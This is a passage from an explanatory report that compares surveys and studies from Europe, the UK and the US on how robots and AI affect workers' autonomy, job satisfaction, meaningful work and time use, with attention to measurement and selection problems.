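The link between robots and lower autonomy had almost disappeared by 2021. A doubling of robots was associated with a loss of 0.63 points in autonomy in 2010 but only 0.07 in 2021. The working paper describes the 2021 effect as positive, though its estimates put it at about zero. Workers may have adapted to robots, but a change in who was surveyed may also explain the difference. The pandemic forced the survey to switch from home visits to telephone calls, and 54% of respondents had higher education, up from around 30% in earlier rounds. People with higher education were less likely to lose autonomy. The estimated loss of meaning was nearly as large in 2021 as in 2010.

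### What workers in nine countries think of automation

*Automation from the Worker's Perspective* (Armstrong, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports on a survey of workers in the United States, Japan, Australia and six European countries (the United Kingdom, Germany, France, Italy, Spain and Poland). Ipsos, a polling company, ran the survey in January 2024. Amazon, which uses robots in its operations, paid for it, but the MIT researchers say they designed the survey and did the research independently.

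Participants rated how automation and new technologies affect five aspects of their jobs, on a scale from 1 (negative) to 5 (positive). For autonomy, the survey asked about "control over what you do and when you do it at work". Armstrong and colleagues counted 3 as neutral and obtained these results:

| Aspect of the job | Positive | Neutral | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning and career growth | 49.5% | 35.0% | 15.5% |
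| Safety and comfort | 44.9% | 42.6% | 12.5% |
| Autonomy | 37.9% | 42.2% | 19.9% |
| Job security | 30.5% | 42.5% | 27.0% |
| Pay | 28.8% | 46.4% | 24.8% |

Nearly twice as many people saw a benefit for autonomy as saw a harm, but most saw no benefit. For pay and job security, the two groups were almost equal in size. The survey had no question on whether automation makes work more or less meaningful, so its results can't contradict that part of the European study.

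The totals also depend heavily on the United States. Americans made up 4,833 of the 8,868 workers in the published country figures, and they were among the least optimistic. The share of workers who saw a benefit for autonomy exceeded the share who saw harm by 14 percentage points in the United States and by 40 in Italy. Weighting each country equally would widen the overall gap from 18 points to about 23.

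Poland has the opposite effect on the job security results. Its gap was 49 points, while no other country's was above 20. Without Poland, the overall gap would fall from 3.5 points to less than 1. Poles may be that confident, but a figure so far from the others could also come from a translation or coding problem.

### Complex work and feeling valued

People who spent most or all of their time solving complex problems were more positive about automation. The table shows the share who saw a benefit for autonomy minus the share who saw a harm, in percentage points.

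| Type of work | Office jobs | Physical jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Little routine work, little problem solving | 21 | 18 |
| Much routine work, little problem solving | 11 | 7 |
| Little routine work, much problem solving | 28 | 24 |
| Much routine work, much problem solving | 33 | 25 |

People with more routine work were less optimistic only if they also did little problem solving. An accountant who both enters invoices and traces errors may hope that automation will take over the invoices. Someone who only enters invoices has less to gain. Armstrong and colleagues offer much the same explanation but did not test it.

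Much of the difference between complex and simpler jobs reflects other differences between the people who hold them. Among American workers, frequent problem solving raised the average rating across the five aspects by 0.21 points on the five-point scale when the researchers adjusted for basic traits such as age and income. The increase fell to 0.05 points when they also adjusted for job satisfaction, use of technology, the employer's investments and similar factors. Across all nine countries, it was also 0.05 points.

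In the nine-country analysis, workers who felt very or extremely valued by their employer scored 0.09 points higher. They may trust their employer to use technology in their interest. The researchers adjusted for job satisfaction and trust in people, but a worker's general mood could still explain part of this link, as it could the link between pointless tasks and the wish to delegate.

The survey included an experiment that avoids this problem. Participants read about an imaginary technology called Alpha that their employer was about to introduce. The researchers randomly divided them into three groups. They told the first group nothing more, promised the second a say in how best to use Alpha, and promised the third a bonus if it made them more productive. The promise of a bonus raised the average rating of Alpha's effects by 0.05 points, while the promise of a say did not raise it.

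In the experiment, a sentence about consultation did little to change attitudes toward an imaginary technology. Even the bonus had a very small effect. Armstrong and colleagues point out that participants only read that they could give input, and may have doubted that anyone would listen. The result therefore doesn't mean that workers don't care about having a say, and real influence over a technology that exists may matter much more to them.

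### Why the two studies can both be right

The European respondents described their jobs, and the researchers inferred the effect of robots by comparing industries. The MIT respondents judged the effect of technology themselves. To judge this well, a worker has to imagine her job without the technology, which is hard if it arrived gradually. She may blame a new manager for a faster pace that a machine made possible, or attribute to a machine the freedom that came with a promotion. Comparing industries doesn't rely on workers to identify causes, but differences that seem to come from robots may have other causes.

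The effects in the European study are also too small for most people to notice. Doubling the number of robots lowers autonomy by less than 0.04 standard deviations. A worker who lost that much autonomy could reasonably tell the MIT team that technology had made no difference, even though a statistical analysis can detect the loss across an industry with millions of workers.

The MIT results show how many people saw a benefit, but not whether the gains were as large as the losses. Average autonomy can fall even when more people gain than lose. Suppose that, of ten workers affected by automation, four gain one point of autonomy each, two lose three points each, and four notice nothing. Twice as many people gain as lose, much as in the MIT survey, but average autonomy falls by 0.2 points.

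The studies also cover different workers and technologies. In most countries, at least four-fifths of the MIT participants had office jobs, and the survey asked about automation and new technology in general. The European study covers industrial robots, which mainly lift, weld, pack and move things. Its results for people who work with computers are therefore the most comparable to the MIT results, and those people did not lose autonomy.

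Europeans with repetitive jobs lost the most autonomy, and the MIT participants with routine jobs and little problem solving were likewise the least hopeful about theirs. Even this group was slightly more positive than negative in the MIT survey, however. The results may differ partly because the studies define autonomy differently. For example, a machine could fix the speed and order of a packer's tasks while scheduling software gives her more choice over her shifts. The European index would record the first change as a loss, and the MIT question might record the second as a gain.

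Both surveys probably make automation look somewhat better than it is, because they include only people who have jobs and so leave out, for example, a welder who lost his job to a robot and hasn't found another. The MIT results also mix experience with expectation, since workers could rate the effect of a robot or an AI system they had never used. Armstrong and colleagues describe the answers as reports of "potential benefits". People whose workplaces used more advanced technology were more optimistic, but this may be because optimists seek out such workplaces.

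### What carries over to language-based AI

Whether workers direct a machine or follow it probably matters for AI too. A lawyer who asks a language model for three versions of a clause and picks one resembles the pharmacist, while a call-center worker who reads out replies chosen by software resembles the assistant. Both could be using the same technology, but an average across the two would describe neither well, which is a good reason to separate AI users by what they do with it.

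Robots mostly take over routine physical work, while language models take over writing, analysis and programming. The groups that kept their autonomy when robots arrived may therefore be the most at risk of losing it to language models. Computer users lost no autonomy to robots, perhaps because robots can't do office work. Higher education also protected autonomy in the European study, but that protection could disappear if it existed only because graduates did work that machines couldn't do.

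People who solve complex problems may not stay optimistic either. In January 2024, they could reasonably expect automation to do the routine part of their jobs and leave them the difficult part. AI has since become much better at the difficult part. The accountant who hoped to hand over her invoices might now find that AI can trace the errors too, which she may or may not welcome.

Another difference is that office workers can often choose whether to use a chatbot, and for which tasks, while a packer can't decide whether the factory installs a robot or when it runs. This choice could protect autonomy in a way that robots never did, as long as the employer doesn't make AI compulsory or raise targets to match what AI can produce.

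That freedom makes the effects of AI harder to study. One worker may use it all day while a colleague at the next desk doesn't use it at all, so a single figure for their industry would describe neither. Adoption in other countries would also be a weaker instrument. Language models became available in most rich countries at almost the same time, often while offices were still adjusting to remote work, and the method can't separate the effects of a shared change like remote work from those of the technology.

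Nikolova and colleagues had no data on AI, and they say in their Brookings article that it is unclear whether their findings will hold for newer technologies. The MIT survey covered AI, but its main question grouped AI with robots and other technology, so the answers can't show what people thought of language models in particular.

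## What national surveys in Finland, Germany and the United Kingdom find about AI users

Office workers can often choose whether to use AI, so researchers studying its effects on them need to know which individuals use it. National surveys in Finland, Germany and the United Kingdom have asked workers about this. In Finland, AI users are about as satisfied with their jobs as similar workers who don't use AI, but more engaged in their work. In Germany, regular users became slightly less satisfied. In the UK, people who often work with AI report more say in decisions and more room for their own ideas, but also more worry about losing their jobs. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the surveys asked about different things and the researchers used different methods to account for people with good jobs tending to get AI first.

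### Finland: more engaged but no more satisfied

*AI and Worker Well-Being* (Bryson, Kauhanen and Rouvinen, 2026) uses Statistics Finland's 2023 Quality of Work Life Survey, which 5,742 employees answered. The response rate was 71%, so the sample is less likely than a paid online panel to consist mainly of people who like new technology. The survey's examples of AI included chatbots, machine translation and machine vision. About 9% of employees said they worked with AI themselves, 19% said only others at their workplace did, and 71% said their workplace had none.

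Employees rated their job satisfaction from 1 to 5. For work engagement, they reported how enthusiastic they were about their work, how happy they felt when absorbed in it, and how strong and vigorous they felt on the job. Engagement is close to motivation but differs from work meaningfulness, since people can become absorbed in work they think serves no purpose. The paper reports no results for autonomy.

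The table shows how much higher or lower AI users scored than other employees. It gives separate figures for the 99 people who said it was "totally true" that AI was an essential part of their work. An asterisk marks differences that are statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Outcome and group | No adjustment | Adjusted for person and job | Also adjusted for workplace conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
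| Satisfaction, all users | +0.134\* | +0.053 | −0.040 |
| Satisfaction, AI fully essential | +0.179 | +0.138 | +0.015 |
| Engagement, all users | +0.217\* | +0.103\* | −0.002 |
| Engagement, AI fully essential | +0.399\* | +0.311\* | +0.163\* |

Before adjustment, AI users look better off on both measures. But they are more likely to be managers or professionals and to have a university degree. Once Bryson and colleagues adjusted for such differences, including age, health, industry and remote work, the gaps for users as a whole shrank by more than half. In the unadjusted figures, employees who didn't use AI but worked where others did were 0.098 points more satisfied than those at workplaces without it. They may have benefited indirectly from AI, but more likely, workplaces with AI were better places to work anyway.

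For the last column, the researchers also adjusted for opportunities to develop at work, relations with colleagues and support from supervisors. They describe the results as "a little weaker", which is fair for people who called AI essential, but the link with engagement disappears for users as a whole.

This last adjustment is right if good employers both support their staff and buy AI. In that case it removes a misleading advantage, and ordinary AI use has no link with engagement. But if working with AI gives people new chances to develop, the adjustment removes part of a real benefit. A one-time survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

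### What a null result from 585 users can show

Bryson and colleagues acknowledge that they may have found no link with satisfaction because the survey included too few AI users. For the 585 users, the 95% confidence interval around the adjusted gap in satisfaction runs from about −0.04 to +0.17 standard deviations, so any average harm is likely to be small, but a modest benefit is possible. If it is right to adjust for workplace conditions, the interval runs from −0.14 to +0.04, which is compatible with modest harm and at most a small benefit.

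In Nikolova's Dutch experiment, AI monitoring lowered job satisfaction by 0.15 standard deviations. The Finnish survey had roughly an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size among all users, but only about a one in three chance among the 99 people who called AI fully essential. Its result is therefore least informative about the people whose jobs AI had probably changed most.

The gap in engagement among those 99 people was 0.36 standard deviations, which was large enough to detect. But detectable differences in small groups tend to be overestimates, because smaller differences would have been missed. Engagement may also lead to AI use rather than result from it, since people who are enthusiastic about their work may be quicker to build new tools into it.

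An average near zero can also hide differences between users. Among AI users, 15.5% feared that technology would soon replace their contribution, compared with 5.4% of employees at workplaces without AI. Users without this fear were 0.08 points more satisfied than unworried employees at workplaces without AI, while users with the fear were 0.20 points less satisfied than that same group. Fearful employees at workplaces without AI were less satisfied than their unworried colleagues by a similar amount, so using AI did not seem to strengthen the link between fear and lower satisfaction.

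Among all employees, the fear was no more common in 2023 than in 2018. Bryson and colleagues suggest that high trust and a strong safety net soften the effects of AI on Finnish workers, but they can't test this with data from one country. ETLA, the Finnish research institute where two of them work, adds in *AI Has a Neutral or Even Positive Association with the Well-Being* (2026) that the patterns may change as AI use spreads.

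### Germany: the same people over two decades

The German data come from the Socio-Economic Panel, which interviews the same people repeatedly. Giuntella, Stella and König's 2025 study, which they summarized in a column for VoxEU, a website on economic research, used the panel's answers from 2000 to 2020. They looked at how workers' wellbeing changed after 2010, when AI began to spread in Germany, and whether the change differed for those with more contact with AI.

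Suppose engineers, who have a lot of contact with AI, rated their job satisfaction at 7.5 out of 10 before 2010 and 7.3 afterwards, while gardeners, who have little, went from 7.0 to 6.8. Both groups fell by 0.2 points, so the comparison would show no effect of AI. Any lasting advantage of being an engineer doesn't affect the result, because only changes in satisfaction are compared. The method can still give a wrong answer if something else affected only engineers after 2010, such as heavier competition from abroad.

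Giuntella and colleagues measured both occupational AI exposure and AI use. For exposure, they used an index by the economist Michael Webb that compares the tasks in each occupation with AI patents. For use, they relied on people's answers in the 2020 survey about how often they worked with systems that, for example, process language, recognize images or evaluate information.

By the first measure, exposed workers' life satisfaction, job satisfaction and worries about job security did not change significantly. They reported slightly improved health and worked about half an hour less per week without losing income. By the second measure, people who used AI at least weekly became less satisfied with their lives and jobs by about 0.05 standard deviations, enough to move a person from the 50th percentile to the 48th.

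### Why the two German measures disagree

The simplest explanation is that many people in exposed occupations didn't use AI. If one in five exposed workers used AI and each lost 0.05 standard deviations of satisfaction, the average loss across all exposed workers would be 0.01, which would be almost impossible to detect.

The measures may also cover different kinds of work. Giuntella and colleagues found that exposed workers' jobs became less physically demanding, which probably explains their better health. This suggests that many of them did at least some manual work, where machines can reduce heavy lifting. Someone who checks the output of a document-scanning system every day does not benefit in this way.

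Giuntella and colleagues conclude that how workers perceive and interact with AI may matter more than how exposed their occupation is to it. This is plausible, but the survey question recorded only how often people used AI, not whether they liked it or had any say in how it worked.

The result for AI use is also less secure than the result for exposure. The survey included a question about use only in 2020, so we can't tell when each person started, and some of the decline in satisfaction may have come before they used AI. As with robots, a company in trouble may also cut staff and bring in the technology at the same time. Workers can't have affected their exposure as easily, since it depends on what their occupation involves.

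Neither result covers autonomy or the meaning workers find in their work. The data end before language models came into wide use. Because the study left out everyone who started work after 2010, it covers mostly middle-aged and older employees. Germany's works councils, through which employees can influence new technology, may also have protected these employees.

The German decline is hard to compare with the Finnish null result. The Finnish survey would have missed a true effect of −0.05 standard deviations about six times out of seven. After adjustment for workplace conditions, the Finnish estimate for users was also −0.05 standard deviations, though its margin of error easily includes zero. Both surveys could therefore reflect the same small loss of satisfaction, or no loss.

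### The United Kingdom: more say and more worry

Researchers at the Institute for the Future of Work and University College London asked about 5,000 British employees more directly about autonomy. They published the results in *From technology exposure to job quality* (Soffia, Leiva-Granados and colleagues, 2024) and in the final report of the Pissarides Review (2025), a three-year research program on technology and work. Employees said how often they worked with four kinds of technology and whether technology had improved or worsened 18 aspects of their jobs. The researchers tested whether frequent users of each kind reported different changes from other employees.

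| Technology | Changes for the better | Changes for the worse |
|---|---|---|
| Digital devices such as laptops and smartphones | Learning, choice of where to work, use of own ideas | Career prospects |
| AI software | Decision-making power, use of own ideas, choice of where to work, communication, career prospects, regular schedules, pay | Job security |
| Wearable devices | Pay, regular hours, fairness of evaluation, career prospects | Job security, repetition, workload, safety, antisocial hours, monitoring |
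| Robotics | Pay, career prospects, fairness of evaluation, regular schedules | Job security |

About 61% of employees often worked with digital devices, and just over a fifth often worked with AI. AI stood out for autonomy because its frequent users were more likely to report gains in both decision-making and the use of their own ideas. Wearable devices, which can track a worker's movements, had the most drawbacks.

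The final report gives no effect sizes for AI, so the gains could be large or barely noticeable. For digital devices, it gives an odds ratio above 1.6 for better learning opportunities. If half of other employees reported such an improvement, an odds ratio of 1.6 would mean that about 62% of frequent users did. The 18 aspects and four technologies also make 72 comparisons, and three or four of those would normally pass the 5% significance threshold by chance.

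Another weakness of the survey is that employees judged the effect of technology in general, not of AI specifically. An accountant who uses AI every day but has more freedom because of video meetings would still count as an AI user with more freedom. The Pissarides Review itself blurs this distinction. Its example of AI improving communication is an employee who praised Mural, an online whiteboard, for making it easier to share ideas with colleagues.

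According to the Review, AI also appears to help employees spend more time on the meaningful parts of their work. Their jobs as a whole may still not feel more meaningful. The Review's finding also fits poorly with Soffia and colleagues' finding that AI and automation do little to relieve people of routine work. One manager in the Review's focus groups described how AI can replace one routine task with another. Her company no longer needed a person to write its content, but she now had to proofread everything the AI produced, which took time away from her normal duties.

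Soffia and colleagues conclude that lasting job insecurity cancels out many of the potential gains. One sales representative said their company had replaced a social media marketer with AI tools, which frightened employees at every level. In earlier research, the same team found that employees with more contact with AI had a lower quality of life, while those with more contact with laptops and phones had a higher one. This doesn't contradict the gains in autonomy, because the quality-of-life measure is mainly about health, including mobility, self-care and pain (HR Reporter, *Why some tech has negative outcomes for employee wellbeing*).

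### People with better jobs get AI first

Suppose a bank gives AI to its senior analysts, who already choose their own projects, a year before its call-center staff get it. A survey during that year would find that AI users have more autonomy even if AI had changed nothing about anyone's job, a problem researchers call selection.

*What Drives AI and Robot Adoption?*, by Henseke, Davies and colleagues, uses data on 4,893 workers from Britain's Skills and Employment Survey 2024. The results suggest that workers who use AI are likely to differ considerably from those who don't. Nearly half of the best-paid tenth used software with AI, compared with about a fifth of all workers. Graduates were about 10 percentage points more likely to use it than people who had left education after secondary school, and men were 6 points more likely than women. AI was also more common in workplaces that held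 meetings where staff could express their views. In a simple comparison of users and non-users, the benefits of high pay and a voice at work would therefore look like effects of AI.

Selection can also make AI's effects look worse than they are. Henseke and colleagues also found more AI use among people who said they spent at least three-quarters of their working time rushing to meet tight deadlines. Researchers who ignored this might blame AI for stress that workers had before they started using it.

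AI use in the British survey rose from 15% in the third quarter of 2023 to 24% in the second quarter of 2024. As more people start using AI, users become more like the rest of the workforce. Average autonomy among AI users could then fall from one survey to the next simply because call-center staff, who have less autonomy than analysts, had started using AI too.

The British researchers dealt with selection by asking workers about changes, so in principle an analyst who had always chosen her own projects would report no gain. But as in the MIT survey, people may misjudge what caused a change, for example if they get AI and a promotion in the same year. The results for pay suggest that some did. AI users reported better pay and career prospects, but so did users of robots and wearable devices. It seems more likely that people whose careers are going well get new equipment than that wearable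 devices raise their pay.

The Finnish team could adjust for more factors because Statistics Finland linked the survey to official records. When Bryson and colleagues also accounted for each person's employment and earnings since 2010, the results hardly changed. This makes it less likely that the results arose simply because AI users were already more successful workers. But the records do not measure curiosity or ambition, and curious or ambitious people may both try AI early and enjoy their work.

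The German study deals with selection best, because it compares people with their own past and includes only those who began their careers before AI spread. This mainly strengthens its result for occupational exposure, because a worker's own use of AI still depends partly on her choices and her employer's.

Studies with stronger methods find less favorable results for AI. British users report several gains, most of the Finnish users' advantage disappears after adjustment, and the German study finds no effect on satisfaction or a slight loss. Selection probably explains part of this pattern, but the surveys also took place in different years and asked different questions, which may have contributed.

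A survey by the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, shows that comparing AI users with non-users can be misleading. *AI and Worker Well-Being* (Nakavachara, 2025) analyzed its answers from early 2022 on finance and manufacturing workers in seven countries, including Germany and the UK, whose companies had all adopted AI. Users were 21 percentage points more likely than non-users to say that AI had improved job enjoyment, and 20 points more likely after adjusting for overall job satisfaction.

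But the survey asked users how AI had changed their own enjoyment, and asked non-users how it had changed the enjoyment of workers in their company. Nakavachara also counted "don't know" as no improvement. Non-users have less reason to know how their colleagues feel about AI, so they would probably score lower even if AI hadn't improved anyone's enjoyment.

### Is a moderate amount of AI best?

Several studies, three of which Bryson and colleagues review, suggest that job satisfaction rises with AI up to a point and then falls. Schulz, Bendig and colleagues found this pattern when they compared companies' AI adoption with employees' reviews on Glassdoor. Chiong and Xie studied millions of Glassdoor reviews from after ChatGPT's release and found the largest gains in occupations with moderate AI exposure. Wu, Yang and colleagues found a similar pattern in a Chinese labor survey, especially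 among less skilled workers.

The usual explanation is that a little AI removes boring tasks, while a lot of it makes people fear for their jobs and skills. Researchers often test for such a curve with a formula of this kind:

**Satisfaction = a + b × AI − c × AI²**

If *b* and *c* are both positive, satisfaction peaks when AI equals *b* / (2*c*). For example, the peak is at 4 when *b* is 0.4 and *c* is 0.05. If AI is measured from 0 to 5 and hardly anyone scores above 4, the data show that the gains level off, but the decline after the peak comes mostly from the formula.

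Bryson and colleagues doubt that these findings hold for workers in general. Glassdoor reviewers choose whether to post, so AI enthusiasts and workers badly affected by AI may be overrepresented. Most of the studies also infer people's exposure to AI from their occupation or company. The Chinese survey is representative, but it has no information on individuals' AI use and ends in 2018, before ChatGPT. Bryson and colleagues add that trust and job protection in Finland may prevent the decline that occurs in other countries at high levels of AI.

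The Finnish data themselves show no such curve. Compared with people who didn't use AI, adjusted satisfaction was 0.15 points higher among users who said AI was not at all essential to their work and 0.14 points higher among those who said it was fully essential. For the two groups in between, the difference was close to zero. If anything, the pattern is an upright U, but the two outer groups had only 41 and 99 members, so it could easily be due to chance.

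The studies could also all be right, because they measure different things. A company that relies heavily on AI may lay people off, which would lower satisfaction even among employees who never use it. Glassdoor reviews could show that decline, but comparing AI users with non-users in the same company would not.

Bryson and colleagues contrast their Finnish result with other studies, which mostly find either a benefit or a curved relationship. They don't discuss the German study, which was also representative, asked people about their own AI use and found a slight loss. The Finnish result looks less unusual given that study.

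### Newer surveys that ask about meaning

The 2024 European Working Conditions Survey covered 36,644 workers in 35 countries and asked about both AI and meaning. According to *New technologies reshaping work, not destroying jobs*, a press release from Eurofound, the EU agency that runs the survey, 12% of workers in the EU used generative AI, which produces text or images. Users had fewer monotonous tasks and were more likely to assess the quality of their own work, particularly if they were professionals or managers.

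Most people would welcome fewer monotonous tasks, though professionals and managers probably had fewer to begin with. Assessing one's own work is harder to interpret, because it can reflect trust and autonomy but could also mean that someone spends more of the day checking what AI has written.

Eurofound's *European Working Conditions Survey 2024* reports that more than 80% of EU workers find their work useful and feel they do it well, but that workers have become less able to apply their own ideas and influence how their teams work. British AI users, by contrast, said they were more able to apply their own ideas. These findings are compatible because the European one describes a long-term trend across all workers. Only 12% of those workers used generative AI in 2024, so AI is unlikely to have caused much of the trend.

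Warwick IER's *How the interaction of AI and algorithmic management shapes job quality outcomes* summarizes European research by Sangwoo Lee that helps explain why AI users can have such different experiences. The research looks at AI tools and algorithmic management, which means software that assigns or monitors work. People who used AI with little algorithmic management kept their autonomy and earned well above the typical worker in their country. People who used AI just as much but under close algorithmic control had half that pay advantage. Workers who were managed by software but had no AI tools of their own lost much of their autonomy.

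Lee's groups differ in many ways besides software, so the study can't show that monitoring caused these differences, but it does suggest that surveys should ask about monitoring and AI tools separately. *Equal Provision, Unequal Benefit*, a study of more than 8,000 employees in the EU, combined AI systems, automatic allocation of work and automated tracking into one measure of exposure. It found slightly lower life satisfaction and financial security among exposed workers, which could come from the tracking rather than the AI tools.

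Britain's Skills and Employment Survey 2024 has the most useful questions on meaning. Zhou, Davies and colleagues report in *What Makes Work Meaningful?* that three-quarters of the survey's 5,465 UK participants felt they were doing useful work always or most of the time. They combined this question with two others, about the feeling of a job well done and the sense of belonging, into an index of meaningful work. The index correlated at 0.5 with support from managers, 0.4 with the use of skills, 0.3 with freedom to make decisions about one's tasks, and −0.2 with fear of losing one's job. Its correlation with pay was only 0.03.

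Together with the earlier British results, these figures suggest that AI could make work more meaningful by giving people more say in their tasks, but less meaningful by making them fear for their jobs. The gain in freedom might slightly outweigh an equally large rise in insecurity, though simple correlations like these can't establish that.

The survey could provide a more direct answer, because the same people answered questions about AI use and meaningful work. Henseke and colleagues analyzed the answers about AI use, and Zhou and colleagues analyzed those about meaningful work, but neither team reports whether AI users find their work more meaningful. A comparison would need to adjust for pay, occupation and having a say at work, all of which the survey recorded. Because the survey covers only one period, the comparison still couldn't show whether AI had changed how people felt about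 their jobs.

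## What American workers said in 2026 about AI and their working day

In WORKBank, workers' most common reason for wanting AI to do a task was to free time for higher-value work. In 2026 polls, most Americans who regularly used AI on the job said it saved them time, but there is little evidence that they spent that time on higher-value work. Polls that year about the future found workers fairly evenly split about their own jobs and much more pessimistic about work in general.

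### How much time AI saves and where it goes

*How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026), a report from the polling company Gallup, found that 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year in the third quarter of 2026, and 16% used it daily. Frequent users said they spent less time searching and writing than before they used AI. Most reported no change in collaboration or mental effort. Gallup has previously defined frequent use as a few times a week or more (Bloomberg Government, *Workplace Artificial Intelligence Use Has Doubled in Two Years*, 2025).

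If people had moved from drafting and searching to harder problems, more would probably have noticed a change in mental effort. An analyst who no longer drafts her monthly report may simply produce a second report of the same kind. But better work isn't always more demanding, and the effort she saves on drafting may go into checking what AI wrote. The collaboration result is mildly reassuring, since a chatbot could have replaced some of the support colleagues give each other. However, workers made these comparisons from memory, and people who found AI useless are unlikely to have become frequent users.

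Workers mostly report that AI saves them small amounts of time. The U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026) reports that in March 2026, workers who had used AI in the previous week estimated how many more hours they would have needed without it. A quarter said less than an hour and 31% said one to two hours. Two hours is 5% of a 40-hour week, and if it is saved ten minutes at a time, it may be too scattered to use for a new project.

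*AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026) draws on a survey of 38,375 American adults from the summer of 2026. It reports that 55% of workers did not use AI regularly, while 33% used it at least monthly and saved at least an hour a week. The 9% who saved eight hours or more accounted for over half of all the hours saved. Gaining a full day each week could noticeably change someone's job, so this group is a good place to look for a shift toward more worthwhile work.

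They would also have to account for selection effects. Lazer and colleagues found that time savings rose steeply with education, income and seniority, and senior people usually have more say over how they use the time they save. *AI Benefits at Work Unevenly Distributed* (Jones, 2026), another Gallup report, likewise found that AI users were more likely to hold good jobs already. If the workers who saved the most time turned out to do more interesting work than their colleagues, much of that difference could predate AI.

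Workers may spend some of the time they save on more work. *The goal can't simply be AI usage* (Moore, 2026) reports data from a company that sells monitoring software, which suggest that people who use AI work up to 90 minutes more each day. That figure is the top of a range rather than a typical increase, and people may turn to AI because they already work long hours. In the German panel, by contrast, AI-exposed workers' hours fell slightly, though that was before language models spread.

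The closest thing to direct evidence on new work is a March 2026 poll by the research organization Epoch AI and Ipsos. About 20% of full-time workers said AI had taken over parts of their job, and 15% said it had enabled them to take on new types of work, according to Allwork.Space's *Half of U.S. Adults Used AI Last Week* (2026). The new work could be a project someone had wanted to start for years, or proofreading, as it was for the British manager whose company let AI write its content. A follow-up question on whether workers preferred the new work to the old would have distinguished these cases.

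### The one in five workers who delegate to AI

In a second poll, in July 2026, Epoch AI and Ipsos asked 1,106 employed adults about ten common tasks from O\*NET, such as analyzing data and maintaining records. *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026) reports that 20% of respondents said AI now did all or nearly all of at least one task that they or their team used to give to a coworker or contractor.

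The one in five workers in the headline handed AI tasks they had been giving to another person, rather than tasks they had been doing themselves. The figure therefore doesn't show whether AI relieves people of their own drudgery. The contractor's job may have changed the most, since the contractor was paid for the work and perhaps enjoyed it. Epoch AI notes that replacing people in some tasks doesn't necessarily mean replacing them altogether.

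When workers use AI for tasks they do themselves, it usually does only part of the work. AI did all or nearly all of the task for 10% of those who design computer systems or software, and for less than 7% of those who do each of the other nine tasks. Yet 7.1% of all respondents said AI had taken over data analysis they used to delegate. They were probably thinking of one part of a larger activity. For example, a manager might get a chart from AI that she once requested from a colleague, but still do most of the analysis herself.

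The survey also compared partial help with fuller automation:

| | AI does part of the task | AI does most or all of it |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that now take less time | 37% | 53% |
| Tasks that now take more time | About one in six | About one in six |

AI did only part of the work in the great majority of tasks, and in most of those tasks, workers reported saving no time, so they had none to redirect. Workers reported savings more often when they handed over more of a task, but Epoch AI points out that they may hand over more when they are in a hurry or when AI happens to do the task well. Tasks may also take longer for a good reason, for example if AI lets someone do a more thorough job.

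Workers used 66% of AI's output unchanged or with minor edits, and largely redid only 5%. The output may have been good, or people may have let it through without checking it properly, as many users of coding agents admitted doing. Workers who lightly edit most of what they submit may feel less accomplishment than those who write it themselves, but Epoch AI asked about time and editing, not how the work felt.

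### Workers' own jobs and everyone else's

Groundwork Collaborative, a liberal advocacy group, paid for a poll on what workers expect from AI. In June 2026, Ipsos surveyed a representative sample of 1,533 Americans who had a job or wanted one, and the results came out in August. Ipsos' *Groundwork Collaborative Survey* (2026) includes the full questionnaire, so readers can check the sponsor's interpretation against the questions. Three of the questions differ in time frame (present or future) and scope (the worker's own situation or the whole economy).

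| Question | Better | Worse | No effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| What impact is AI having on your line of work? | 36% | 28% | 34% |
| How will AI affect your own job? (employed people only) | 34% | 30% | 34% |
| How will AI in workplaces affect the worker experience in the US economy? | 30% | 67% | Not offered |

The 30% in the second row consists of 6% who expected AI to replace their job, 12% who expected it to make some tasks harder and 12% who expected it to make the job less fulfilling or satisfying. People gave almost the same answers about their own work in the present and in the future, but the share of pessimistic answers more than doubled when they were asked about the economy.

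The NationofChange headline *Two-thirds of US workers expect AI to make their jobs worse* (2026) applies the 67% figure to workers' own jobs, but the correct figure for those is 30%.

The jump from 30% to 67% could occur without many people holding opposite views about themselves and others, because the question about the economy had only two answers. If everyone who expected no effect on their own job chose "worse" when "no effect" wasn't an option, that alone would bring the total to 64%. Each answer also combined several ideas. The negative one was about job losses and more pressure to be productive, while the positive one was about escaping repetitive tasks and getting help with challenging ones. Someone who expected AI to eliminate some jobs and make the remaining ones more interesting had to choose between them.

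Groundwork Collaborative's *AI at Work* (2026) reports that 46% of workers with a college degree expected AI to improve their own job, compared with 19% of those with a high school education. Expectations for the economy, however, were much the same at every level of education. If about 67% of graduates thought AI would make work worse in general, at least 13% must have thought this while expecting it to improve their own job, because 46% and 67% add up to 113%.

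Workers earning under $50,000 were about as likely as other workers to expect AI to make their jobs worse through harder or less fulfilling tasks. More than one in five expected this, a figure Groundwork Collaborative emphasizes, compared with 24% of all employed people. However, one in ten low earners expected AI to replace their job, twice the share among high earners, and only 19% expected an improvement, against 40% of people earning at least $100,000, as Semafor reports. That leaves roughly half of the low earners, who expected no effect or skipped the question. This makes sense for people who have little contact with AI, and half of those who earned under $50,000 and had no degree never used it at work.

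The data therefore only partly support the brief's subtitle, "Gains at the Top, Pressure for Everyone Else". Workers could mention pressure only in the question about the whole economy, and rich and poor workers answered that question similarly.

Among people without a job, 41% said AI was currently harming their line of work, compared with 27% of employed people. Surveys of employees leave out people without a job. The poll can't show whether any of them lost a job because of AI, and people who are struggling to find work may blame AI for a weak job market.

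In the same poll, 51% of employees who used AI at least a few times a month said they did so mostly or only by choice, 14% said mostly or only because their employer required it, and 34% said it was a mix. Employers therefore already have some part in the decision for nearly half of these users, which weakens the hope that office workers will keep their autonomy because they can decide when to use AI.

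### Why the gap can be reasonable

Other pollsters find the same gap for job losses. In Quinnipiac University's March 2026 poll, *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), seven in ten Americans thought AI would cut jobs, while 30% feared that their own could become obsolete, according to TechSpot. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that Gallup found a similar level of personal worry, with 27% of workers in 2026 concerned that technology could make their job obsolete, up seven percentage points in a year.

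Workers can be right to expect both that AI will reduce the number of jobs and that they will keep their own. If AI will eliminate two of ten jobs in an office, all ten workers can correctly predict that there will be fewer jobs, and eight can correctly expect to keep theirs. Holding both beliefs therefore does not necessarily mean that people think misfortune only happens to others.

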